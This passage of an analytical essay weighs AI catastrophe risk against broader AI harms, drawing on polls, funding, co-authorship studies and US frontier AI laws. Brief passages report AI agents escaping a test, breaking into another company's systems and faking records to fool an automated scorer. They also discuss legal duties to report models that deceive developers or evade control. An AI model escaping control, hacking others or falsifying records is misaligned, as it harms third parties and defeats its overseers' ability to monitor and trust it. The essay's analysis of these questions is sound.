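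Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 that does not require a superintelligence. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake documents and recordings are so common that public debate barely functions, and criminals use household devices to attack infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. Governments struggle to restore order because many people no longer believe what they hear, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

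Other writers have described similar paths. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one in which AI displaces workers until many people cannot afford basic necessities. Making AI less capable is a hard way to prevent this because people want capable AI. Most of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that communities could lose the local knowledge that helps them manage ecosystems and recover from shocks. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may gradually erode institutions. Their 2026 essay cites Kasirzadeh's concept and gives the example of chatbots that send news sites far fewer readers than search engines did.

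If smaller harms can accumulate into a collapse, the difference in scale between the two agendas becomes less clear, because a harm's expected loss then includes its contribution to the chance of collapse as well as its direct damage. If cutting the certain harm in the example by a tenth also took one in a million off the chance of a collapse that would kill everyone, it would save another 8,000 lives in expectation. Work by a labour ministry or a fraud regulator could therefore reduce catastrophic risk even if that isn't its purpose.

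The argument that social harms can contribute to a collapse is easy to abuse, because people can invent a story linking almost any harm to one. Kasirzadeh does not claim that every social harm contributes. A useful test is whether the harm makes it harder for society to notice and correct problems. Fake videos that leave courts unable to trust video evidence might do this, while a false arrest that a court corrects probably doesn't.

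The scenario also has weak points. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but the world recovered, so it is not evidence that a collapse would be permanent. The scenario's trigger, simultaneous blackouts across three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the scenario does not show that a small shock would be enough to cause a collapse.

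### What evidence would show accumulation

The Internet Watch Foundation found a terrible rise in AI-generated abuse videos, but a growing number of harms does not show whether society is becoming worse at recovering from shocks. That ability has to be measured directly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that researchers cannot test for extinction, but they can estimate the probability that an essential service survives or recovers from a specified disruption. They can also measure how quickly institutions respond.

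For example, regulators could record how long hospitals, banks and electricity companies take to restore service after cyberattacks of similar size. Recovery times that lengthened every year would be evidence of weakening, as would attacks on one bank that increasingly disrupted others, or small faults that caused more damage than similar faults used to. OpenAI took two months to notice its agents' exploits, and a series of such measurements across companies would show whether detection was getting slower.

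Researchers would also have to show that AI was responsible, since trust in governments and newspapers can fall for many other reasons. The best evidence would come from comparing otherwise similar regions or industries that adopted AI at different times, and finding that resilience fell after adoption in each. If harms increased but recovery times stayed the same or shortened, as might happen when banks learn to stop a new kind of fraud, that would be evidence against accumulation.

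Even good data might give little warning. Kasirzadeh compares the process to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure, and she lists how to identify early warning signs as an open question. Simulating these interactions, as she proposes, could help researchers decide what to measure, but a simulation can only reflect the connections its designers put in. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends research on strengthening economic, biological and information security, because AI may cause a cascade of different harms. That work would be useful whether or not those harms add up to a collapse.

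### Disagreements about facts and about values

A disagreement is about values rather than facts if it would remain after both sides accepted the same numbers. Richards and colleagues mostly disagree with the safety agenda about facts, such as how likely extinction is, so stronger evidence should change their minds. How an extra million dollars would affect each danger and whether small harms accumulate are also factual questions.

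Two people who agreed on every probability could still differ about how much priority the worst-off should have, whether future generations count, and whether a sure benefit is better than a gamble with the same expected value. Who should bear the burden of proof is also partly a question of values. Price places it on those who would dismiss the danger, because a mistake could kill everyone, while Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who would restrict AI development, because governments owe people reasons for limiting their freedom. Both positions can support precautions that impose little burden, but they conflict over measures such as a ban on releasing powerful models openly.

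Some of these value judgements matter only at certain probabilities. In the example, if future generations do not count, the priority given to the worst-off affects the ranking only when the probability of catastrophe is between 0.0125% and 0.125%. Below that range, the certain harm has the larger expected loss even if the worst-off get no priority, and above it the catastrophe does, however much priority they get. The superforecasters' estimate, about 0.05% per decade, is inside the range, while the AI experts' median, about 0.4% per decade, is above it. The range would rise or fall with the size of the certain harm.

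## Whether the two agendas compete for attention, money and researchers

Comparing the two dangers matters most if work on one leaves less for the other. The *distraction argument* is the claim that attention to AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from broader AI harms. This could be true of news coverage and funding, since a newspaper has one front page and a foundation can spend a grant only once. But it may not be true of worry, because people can become more afraid of AI agents without becoming less afraid for their jobs.

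### The distraction argument

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that talk of humanity's end focuses on speculative future abilities, diverts attention from harms that AI has demonstrably done, and suits technology companies. An executive who talks about taming a future superintelligence sounds responsible, makes the product sound powerful, and may face fewer questions about the product already on sale.

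Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a milder version of the argument in an Axios interview in November 2026. He thinks people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but he has many other worries about things that are already going to happen. The main one he describes is work, where he wants policies that encourage employers to use AI to help their staff instead of replacing them. He fears that if the panic is about AI killing everyone, nobody will be able to discuss anything else (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*).

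The argument is strongest in a form close to Mollick's, because it then doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith or on catastrophe being impossible. The people AI harms today are often benefit claimants, job applicants or suspects, who have little influence and depend on journalists and politicians to look at their cases. Extinction would affect everybody, including those journalists and politicians, so stories about it have an advantage in attracting attention, however strong or weak the evidence is. Preventing extinction is also a task that nobody can ever declare finished. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the result as "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with the speculative risks.

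In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess the argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. Critics say, for example, that it increases hype and investment, or that it lets companies steer public discussion towards the future. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it leads anyone to neglect present harms. Investment in AI and talk of extinction both grew after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but ChatGPT's success could explain both. They also find that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage a brand. They accept that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract people from those harms.

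### Experiments with headlines

The claim that talk of existential risk draws public concern away from AI's immediate harms is the easiest to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. Study 1 (February) had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

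Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about immediate harms, such as bias, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the tone the same across topics, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi decided this question mixed up probability and severity, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 included all three questions. The table shows how the existential headlines affected each rating.

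| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
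| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P-values for the number of tests because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would probably pass that threshold by chance even if none were true.

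The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm also rose, when they should have fallen if the distraction argument were right about public concern. Only the increase in Study 1 was statistically significant. People still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, where people who had read about existential threats thought that immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. Its adjusted P-value of 0.051 is too close to the 0.05 threshold to be a good reason for dismissing it. Study 3 gives a better reason for doubt. It had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement, whereas each person in Study 2 rated only one, and the rating rose by 0.11. That figure and its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 imply that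 the true effect in Study 3 probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with one of 0.42. However, Study 3 was not an exact repeat of Study 2. Half the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so an effect confined to Britain would not have appeared in Study 3.

The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction and can rule out a large effect on these ratings among Americans who have just read five headlines.

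The participants saw five headlines in one sitting, and an experiment that ends after a few minutes cannot detect whether hearing about extinction every day gradually makes job losses seem minor. The ratings also did not force participants to choose between dangers. Someone can give every danger nine out of ten, but a voter has one vote, and a minister can put only a few bills before parliament in a year. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings too, which do force a choice, but they tested the distraction argument on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots as if they were people, concludes that the experiments weigh against a simple version of the distraction argument about individuals. The experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention. The review contrasts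 them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

Worry about catastrophe might even help the agenda on broader AI harms. In a student's survey of 82 people, respondents who were more concerned about AI safety were also somewhat more concerned about AI bias, with a correlation of 0.28. Respondents who answered the safety questions first expressed more support for policies against bias than people who had not yet been asked about safety. They were no less concerned about bias and no less willing to fund research on it. Asking about bias first made no significant difference to support for safety policies. The sample is too small to give much confidence in the size of these relationships, but the results agree with Study 1, where the existential headlines made people rate immediate harms slightly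 higher.

### A resignation and the polls that followed

In September 2026 the American public was heavily exposed to warnings about catastrophic AI risk. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post on X, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). He said his former colleagues sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days, the leaders of rival laboratories agreed that it was time to slow down, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. President Trump said the only guardrail the United States needed was a "strong and smart" president, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering.

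By 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If people had a fixed amount of worry, their concern about ordinary harms should have shrunk as this story spread.

There is no sign that it did. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, when the story was about a week old. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using AI to harm others. Many were still concerned that AI would take jobs, as in earlier CBS polls. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans were at least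 somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When made to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing so.

ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that in an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54% that it would increase economic inequality. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, even though the poll came six weeks after a resignation over extinction. About two-thirds opposed building new data centres in the United States.

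These polls cannot show whether worry about work dipped in September, because no two of them asked the same question about it. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of adults in June expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. The 65% in October saw a "high risk" of many jobs disappearing, which is a different and more alarming claim, so the six-point difference is not evidence of a trend.

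Wording strongly affects the results of such polls. Fear of extinction was 73% in Quinnipiac's poll and 33% in the ABC poll, taken three weeks apart. People can be "somewhat concerned" that something could potentially happen without thinking the risk is high. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compares five surveys of general attitudes to AI and shows that many people choose a middle answer when offered one. In Pew's survey, 37% said they were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were mainly excited. Despite the differences in wording, more people were negative than positive in all five surveys.

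The differences between political groups are more informative, because the people in one poll all answered the same questions. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. For economic inequality, the figures were 66% and 36%. Democrats worried more about both, whereas if people had a fixed amount of worry, the party more worried about extinction would have worried less about inequality. The long-term trend is similar. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Liberals are also the most likely to support action on discrimination, so the growth in fear of extinction has come from the natural supporters of the ethics agenda. None of these pollsters asked whether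 liberals now give that agenda less of their time.

Pollsters also decide which harms people get to express concern about. ABC News reports answers on five risks, and discrimination is not among them.

### What the news covered

Most people say they are worried about AI when asked, but in October 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who distrust forecasts of extinction, pointed out that about half a percent of Americans name AI or computers when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem. Because so few people follow the subject closely, the rare story that reaches them strongly influences what they think the subject is.

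Narayanan and Kapoor read the Coxon episode as evidence that the media favour stories about extinction over better-grounded concerns. The news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face produced a few headlines. Coxon's resignation got orders of magnitude more attention, although it revealed no new incident. They argue that the break-in drew less attention because stories about hacking appear every day and this attack did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas everyone can picture the end of the world. They add that safety researchers were frustrated that the summer's events had not reached the public, so they were eager to talk to journalists when a resignation gave them the chance.

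Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, gives a complementary explanation. He argues that earlier warnings had little effect, but that during 2026 the Hugging Face break-in and AI's advances in mathematics made people outside the industry more receptive by persuading them that AI might matter to them. He adds that some of the most extreme views, those that put a moderate probability on mass extinction, were the ones that reached the public.

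If this is right, the episode is good evidence that predictions of extinction attract more news coverage than a documented hack. It is weaker evidence for the distraction argument, because the break-in got little coverage before Coxon resigned, so his resignation cannot have caused that neglect. His resignation may have renewed attention to the break-in, since the Reuters report on the September poll reminded readers that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked another company. The break-in is also a safety story, because it involved AI agents getting out of control. The competition that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is therefore mostly between documented safety incidents and predictions of future ones.

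Testing the distraction argument would mean counting stories about wrongful arrests, biased hiring and abusive imagery before and after September, and checking that nothing else explained a fall. Coverage of these harms could have fallen if editors had a fixed amount of space for AI and filled it with stories about extinction, or risen if they decided that readers were now interested in AI and published more on every AI topic. Axios asked Mollick about extinction and he used the interview to talk about jobs, which is a small example of the second effect.

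### What politicians did

Politicians' time is more limited than newspaper space. On 29 September, Trump met technology executives at the White House and said afterwards that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. This is close to what Hanna and Bender would have predicted, because public alarm about extinction ended, for the moment, with companies in charge of their own rules. Swoboda and colleagues named self-regulation as one of the more plausible ways for executives to distract from present harms.

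It is hard to say what the alarm displaced, because the House of Representatives was in recess until November, which left little legislative time for any issue. The public also wanted more than self-regulation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Such a standard could cover hiring tools as well as AI agents, depending on how legislators word it.

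Some people outside AI ethics also suspect that companies profit from fear of extinction. According to Hindustan Times, people who want AI to develop faster described Coxon's resignation as part of a coordinated plot to get stronger global regulations that would favour the largest companies. They pointed to the non-profits that quickly amplified his statements, some of whose funders have links to effective altruism. Coxon says he made the decision alone and asked friends and members of the safety community for advice afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think the warnings are mistaken but sincere. They attribute the unanimous response to a community that was already anxious, and doubt that anyone coordinated it.

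### Money

Money is the hardest of the three resources to share, and the evidence about it is the poorest. Two American announcements from 2025 give a rough sense of scale. In February, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder with roots in effective altruism, offered about $40 million over five months for technical research on AI safety. In October, ten foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, launched Humanity AI, which promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security.

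The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that broader harms receive more money. The frontier-risk figure is for one call for proposals from a funder that also makes other AI grants. The $100 million a year for broader harms is a joint pledge, and the foundations might have spent part of it on similar work anyway. "Security" in that pledge could also include some frontier risks. Neither figure covers government institutes, universities or the AI companies, which employ many safety researchers and could easily outspend the foundations.

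Grant labels are not much help in working out how much money each field receives. For example, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, partly funded Kasirzadeh's work on a comparison of the two fields, which she published with Gyevnár. That money could reasonably be counted as funding for either safety or ethics.

Even good figures for total spending on each agenda would not show that one takes money from the other, because that depends on where the grants would have gone otherwise. Donors who came to AI safety through effective altruism were often choosing between it and causes such as malaria or animal welfare. If they lost interest in AI catastrophe, most of their money might go back to those causes and little of it to research on hiring software. Competition is more plausible at a public research council with a fixed AI budget, where money for a new programme on catastrophic risks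 has to come from other AI work. The best evidence would be such a council's spending before and after it added a safety programme. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave funding out of their study, but they acknowledge that it may be a primary cause of the hostility between the fields and ask whether some funders encourage confrontation more than cooperation.

### Who writes papers with whom

Researchers' time is limited too, and their publications record how they spend it. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They selected those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, leaving 6,442. They classified papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They classified authors the same way, by adding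 up the scores of their papers.

The two fields were almost the same size, with 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. If safety had been drawing many researchers away from ethics, one might expect a gap by 2025. But a six-year total could hide a recent shift, and the conference count omits much of the safety work that researchers publish only online.

Roytburg and Miller linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Their main finding is that 83.1% of the links joined people on the same side, safety or ethics. They call this evidence of a schism and describe these links as joining authors who work exclusively on one or the other.

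That description cannot be right. Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 27% were pure safety, 22% were pure ethics and 51% were mixed, meaning they had written on both subjects. A pure safety author can never have written a paper with a pure ethics author, because their joint paper would contain safety keywords, ethics keywords or both, which would make at least one of them mixed. If the calculation covered only pure authors, every link would be within one side. The 16.9% of links that cross over must therefore involve mixed authors, whom Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned to the side they wrote about more.

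The other published percentages fit this reading. Safety authors had 73.5% of their links with their own side, and ethics authors had 68.2%. If the calculation includes only these two groups, those figures give an overall share of 83.1%, which matches the reported one.

About half of established researchers have published on both subjects, but most collaborations join people who lean the same way. There is still a divide, because only about half of collaborations would be between people on the same side if researchers chose co-authors without regard to side. But this divide is much easier to cross than one between exclusive specialists.

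The 51% of established researchers counted as mixed have used the vocabulary of both fields, but probably fewer work in both. Someone who wrote one paper that mentions fairness and another that mentions reward hacking counts as mixed, even if they have never thought about how the two relate. People who publish more also have more chances to use keywords from both lists, which is partly why only 18% of all 20,690 authors were mixed.

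Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connections between the fields are fragile because they depend on a few people. The abstract says that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridges, but the measurement behind this is of authors. They took the shortest chain of co-authors joining each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and found that 88.1% of these chains passed through the best-connected 5% of authors. The figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, because in any network of co-authors a few prolific people sit on most of the routes between any two groups. Removing the 100 best-connected authors also damaged the connections between both the real groups and the shuffled ones.

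The better evidence that the two fields are separate is the distance between their researchers in the co-authorship network. After five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher are connected, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. The fields are therefore modestly farther apart than expected by chance.

None of this shows that the fields compete. Cardiologists rarely write papers with dentists, but that doesn't mean they distract one another. Separation may lead researchers in one field to reinvent what the other already knows, which is a different problem from competition.

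### Who engages with whom

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers say about the other field. Their 3,555 papers comprise 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, including preprints from 35 safety laboratories and researchers. They distinguish four ways of handling the tension between the fields:

- **Radical confrontation** tries to discredit the other side.
- **Disengagement** avoids the subject.
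- **Compartmentalised coexistence** puts the two agendas next to each other, as when a conference has a fairness session and an alignment session and nobody attends both.
- **Critical bridging** sets out where the fields disagree and looks for problems they can work on together.

GPT-6 Luna, a language model, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed papers that scored below 3 on both, 95.4% of the total, as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 were examples of coexistence, 59 of bridging and 32 of confrontation.

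Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field, which does not fit the distraction argument's claim that the two are fighting over the same resources. "Disengagement" is a loaded word for many of these papers, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to address the tension. A paper about the inner workings of a neural network may leave out fairness simply because fairness has no bearing on its subject.

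Open hostility came mostly from the ethics side. About 1.5% of ethics papers were confrontational, compared with 0.3% of safety papers. Among papers that mentioned the other field, the figures were 5.5% and 0.9%. Häggström had the same impression from essays and interviews. Some of the confrontational ethics papers make the distraction argument, and others argue that fears about losing control assume that AI works better than it does. Safety papers were about twice as likely as ethics papers to practise coexistence and nearly twice as likely to attempt bridging. This could mean that safety researchers are more open-minded, or that they have less reason to attack the other field because governments and companies already listen to them.

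These figures depend on a language model's judgement, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked by scoring 272 papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. At first it was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas, which is mediocre. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if persuaded, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures are not an independent check, because the model's reasons had influenced the human scores. Scores from a second team that never saw those reasons would provide a better check.

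The 95.4% figure is still fairly reliable. They checked all 172 papers that the model had first placed outside the disengaged group, and a random 100 of the roughly 3,400 it had placed inside. Even if the model was right about all 100, it could plausibly have misclassified about 100 of the remaining papers as disengaged. Correcting those would raise the number of engaged papers by more than half, but over 90% would still be disengaged. The comparisons between the smaller groups are less reliable because only six of the confrontational papers were about safety, so a few different classifications would change the ratio.

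### Shared problems and conflicting remedies

AI safety and AI ethics researchers often study the same things, even when they ignore one another. A single researcher sorted papers from both fields by the risks and remedies in their titles and abstracts, and found several risks that both address, including misleading benchmarks, weak governance, poor records of where training data came from, and malicious use. Some remedies also overlap. For example, both fields have developed ways to find out what people value and to train systems accordingly, although safety researchers usually write about reward models and ethics researchers about participation or diverse values.

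The two fields engage each other most directly, and also disagree, over value alignment, the attempt to make systems act on human values. Bridging papers tend to start from a safety technique, such as training a model on a written set of principles, and discuss whose principles it should use. Confrontational papers question whether anyone can combine conflicting values into one target at all. Both kinds of paper largely ignore engineering. About a fifth of the disengaged papers deal with making systems robust against attack, but none of the 59 bridging or 32 confrontational papers do.

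A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then sorted the 163 engaged papers into themes. Nobody checked its work against an independent reading, so the results are tentative. The most common theme, found in about three-quarters of the papers from each field, was that claims about safety need better evidence. Ethics researchers complained that many benchmarks do not define what they measure, and safety researchers complained that tools for detecting whether a model is being truthful may be detecting something else, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. The papers endorsed a risk or remedy in 71% of the cases the model recorded, accepted it with conditions in most of the rest, and rejected it outright in only 1.4%.

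Some of those conditions are real conflicts between the agendas that the distraction argument overlooks. Methods for reducing toxic language, for instance, have made models' predictions more biased against marginalised groups. Making a system both robust against attack and protective of people's privacy is provably harder than doing either alone. The agendas compete in these cases because a developer has to put both safeguards into the same model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that researchers test the safeguards together and record who bears the harm when one weakens the other. That would require people from both fields to work on the same experiments, which they now seldom do.

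## How laws and public institutions separate the two kinds of harm

Legislators have to specify which harms a law covers and who must prevent them. American states have mostly written separate laws for catastrophes involving the largest models and for unfair decisions about individuals. The European Union (EU) covers both in one law, with different duties and start dates for each.

### The American frontier laws

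Three states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, although she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the US population but 40% of its AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

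The definitions are worded almost identically in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California law in a database of AI legislation. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *frontier developer* is anyone who trains one. The heaviest duties fall on *large* frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Only a handful of companies probably qualify, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

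*Catastrophic risk* has a narrower meaning in these laws than in most of the debate. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

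- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, as well as information that people could find in much the same form without a model.

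Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and then follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Models can cause harm during internal use, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. None of the three laws sets a level of danger above which a company may not release a model. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules or misleading the public about them.

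The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and penalties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Published framework | Required now | Required from 2027 | Required from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
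| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Some press and legal summaries get these details wrong. WTOP News reports that New York requires an audit, but the amended Act does not require one. The National Law Review says Illinois's incident reporting and whistleblower rules start in 2028, but the Act sets no later date for them, so they should take effect with the rest of the law in 2027.

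### Three cases

Suppose that over two years, sixty people kill themselves after long conversations in which the same chatbot encouraged them. The death toll exceeds the threshold, but the laws require the deaths to result from a single incident and do not define "incident". On an ordinary reading, deaths at different times and places would be separate incidents.

The wording makes it difficult for the families' lawyer to argue that the incident was the release of a faulty version that reached all users at once, like OpenAI's flattering update. The incident has to involve the *model* doing one of the listed things, and releasing a model is something the company does. Legislators also know how to add harms together when they want to. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, counted the damage from a series of cyberattacks.

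Even if a court added up the deaths, the definition would cover them only if the chatbot's conduct were one of the crimes the law names, which are murder, assault, extortion and theft. Encouraging a suicide is a crime in California, but it is a separate offence from murder and is not on that list. The definition therefore probably does not cover the sixty deaths, for two independent reasons.

The answer might change if the chatbot had coached one man who then shot 51 people. That would be a single incident, and a human who knowingly helps a murderer can be guilty of murder. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, raised a similar case when he argued for it, telling reporters there had already been an "AI-inspired mass shooting". But coaching might not count as the model "engaging in" the crime, since a person pulled the trigger.

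Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects 200,000 applicants, and each loses $6,000 as a result. The total loss of $1.2 billion is above the threshold for property damage, but the definition does not cover this case. A model trained on loan records to produce credit scores is not a general-purpose model, so the lender is not a frontier developer. If the lender had used a frontier model instead, the rejections would still be 200,000 separate decisions, none of them theft or any other conduct on the list. A loan that somebody never received may not count as lost property either.

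Finally, suppose that an AI agent escapes from a test and wipes the servers of a company that stores other firms' data, causing $1.2 billion in losses. Legislators wrote the definition for this kind of case. The agent has carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded its developer's control, and the damage comes from a single incident. The only difficulty is deciding which losses count. The laws include damage to intangible property, which should cover destroyed data, but exclude any fall in the value of shares. If $400 million of the $1.2 billion was a drop in the victim's share price, only $800 million would count and the incident would fall below the threshold.

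The definitions therefore cover one of the three cases and exclude the one with the most deaths. They exclude the lender because these laws were never meant for lenders. The chatbot's exclusion is harder to explain, because its maker is one of the few companies the laws regulate.

### What developers have to report

The duty to report covers *critical safety incidents*, which the laws define separately. One type is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Another is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, and a single death is enough. The laws do not define "loss of control". A chatbot that responds as its training made it respond, in a conversation the company could have ended, is probably not out of control in the sense legislators meant.

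Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The July agents might qualify, since they faked records during a test of hacking, not deception. OpenAI could argue that they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not its staff.

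Under these laws, a developer could therefore have to report an agent that hurt nobody but have no duty to report sixty deaths. There is a case for requiring the first report, because a model that disables its monitoring is a warning about something much worse, and the state can act on the warning only if it knows about it. There is no similar justification for not requiring developers to report the deaths.

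### Older laws that cover both

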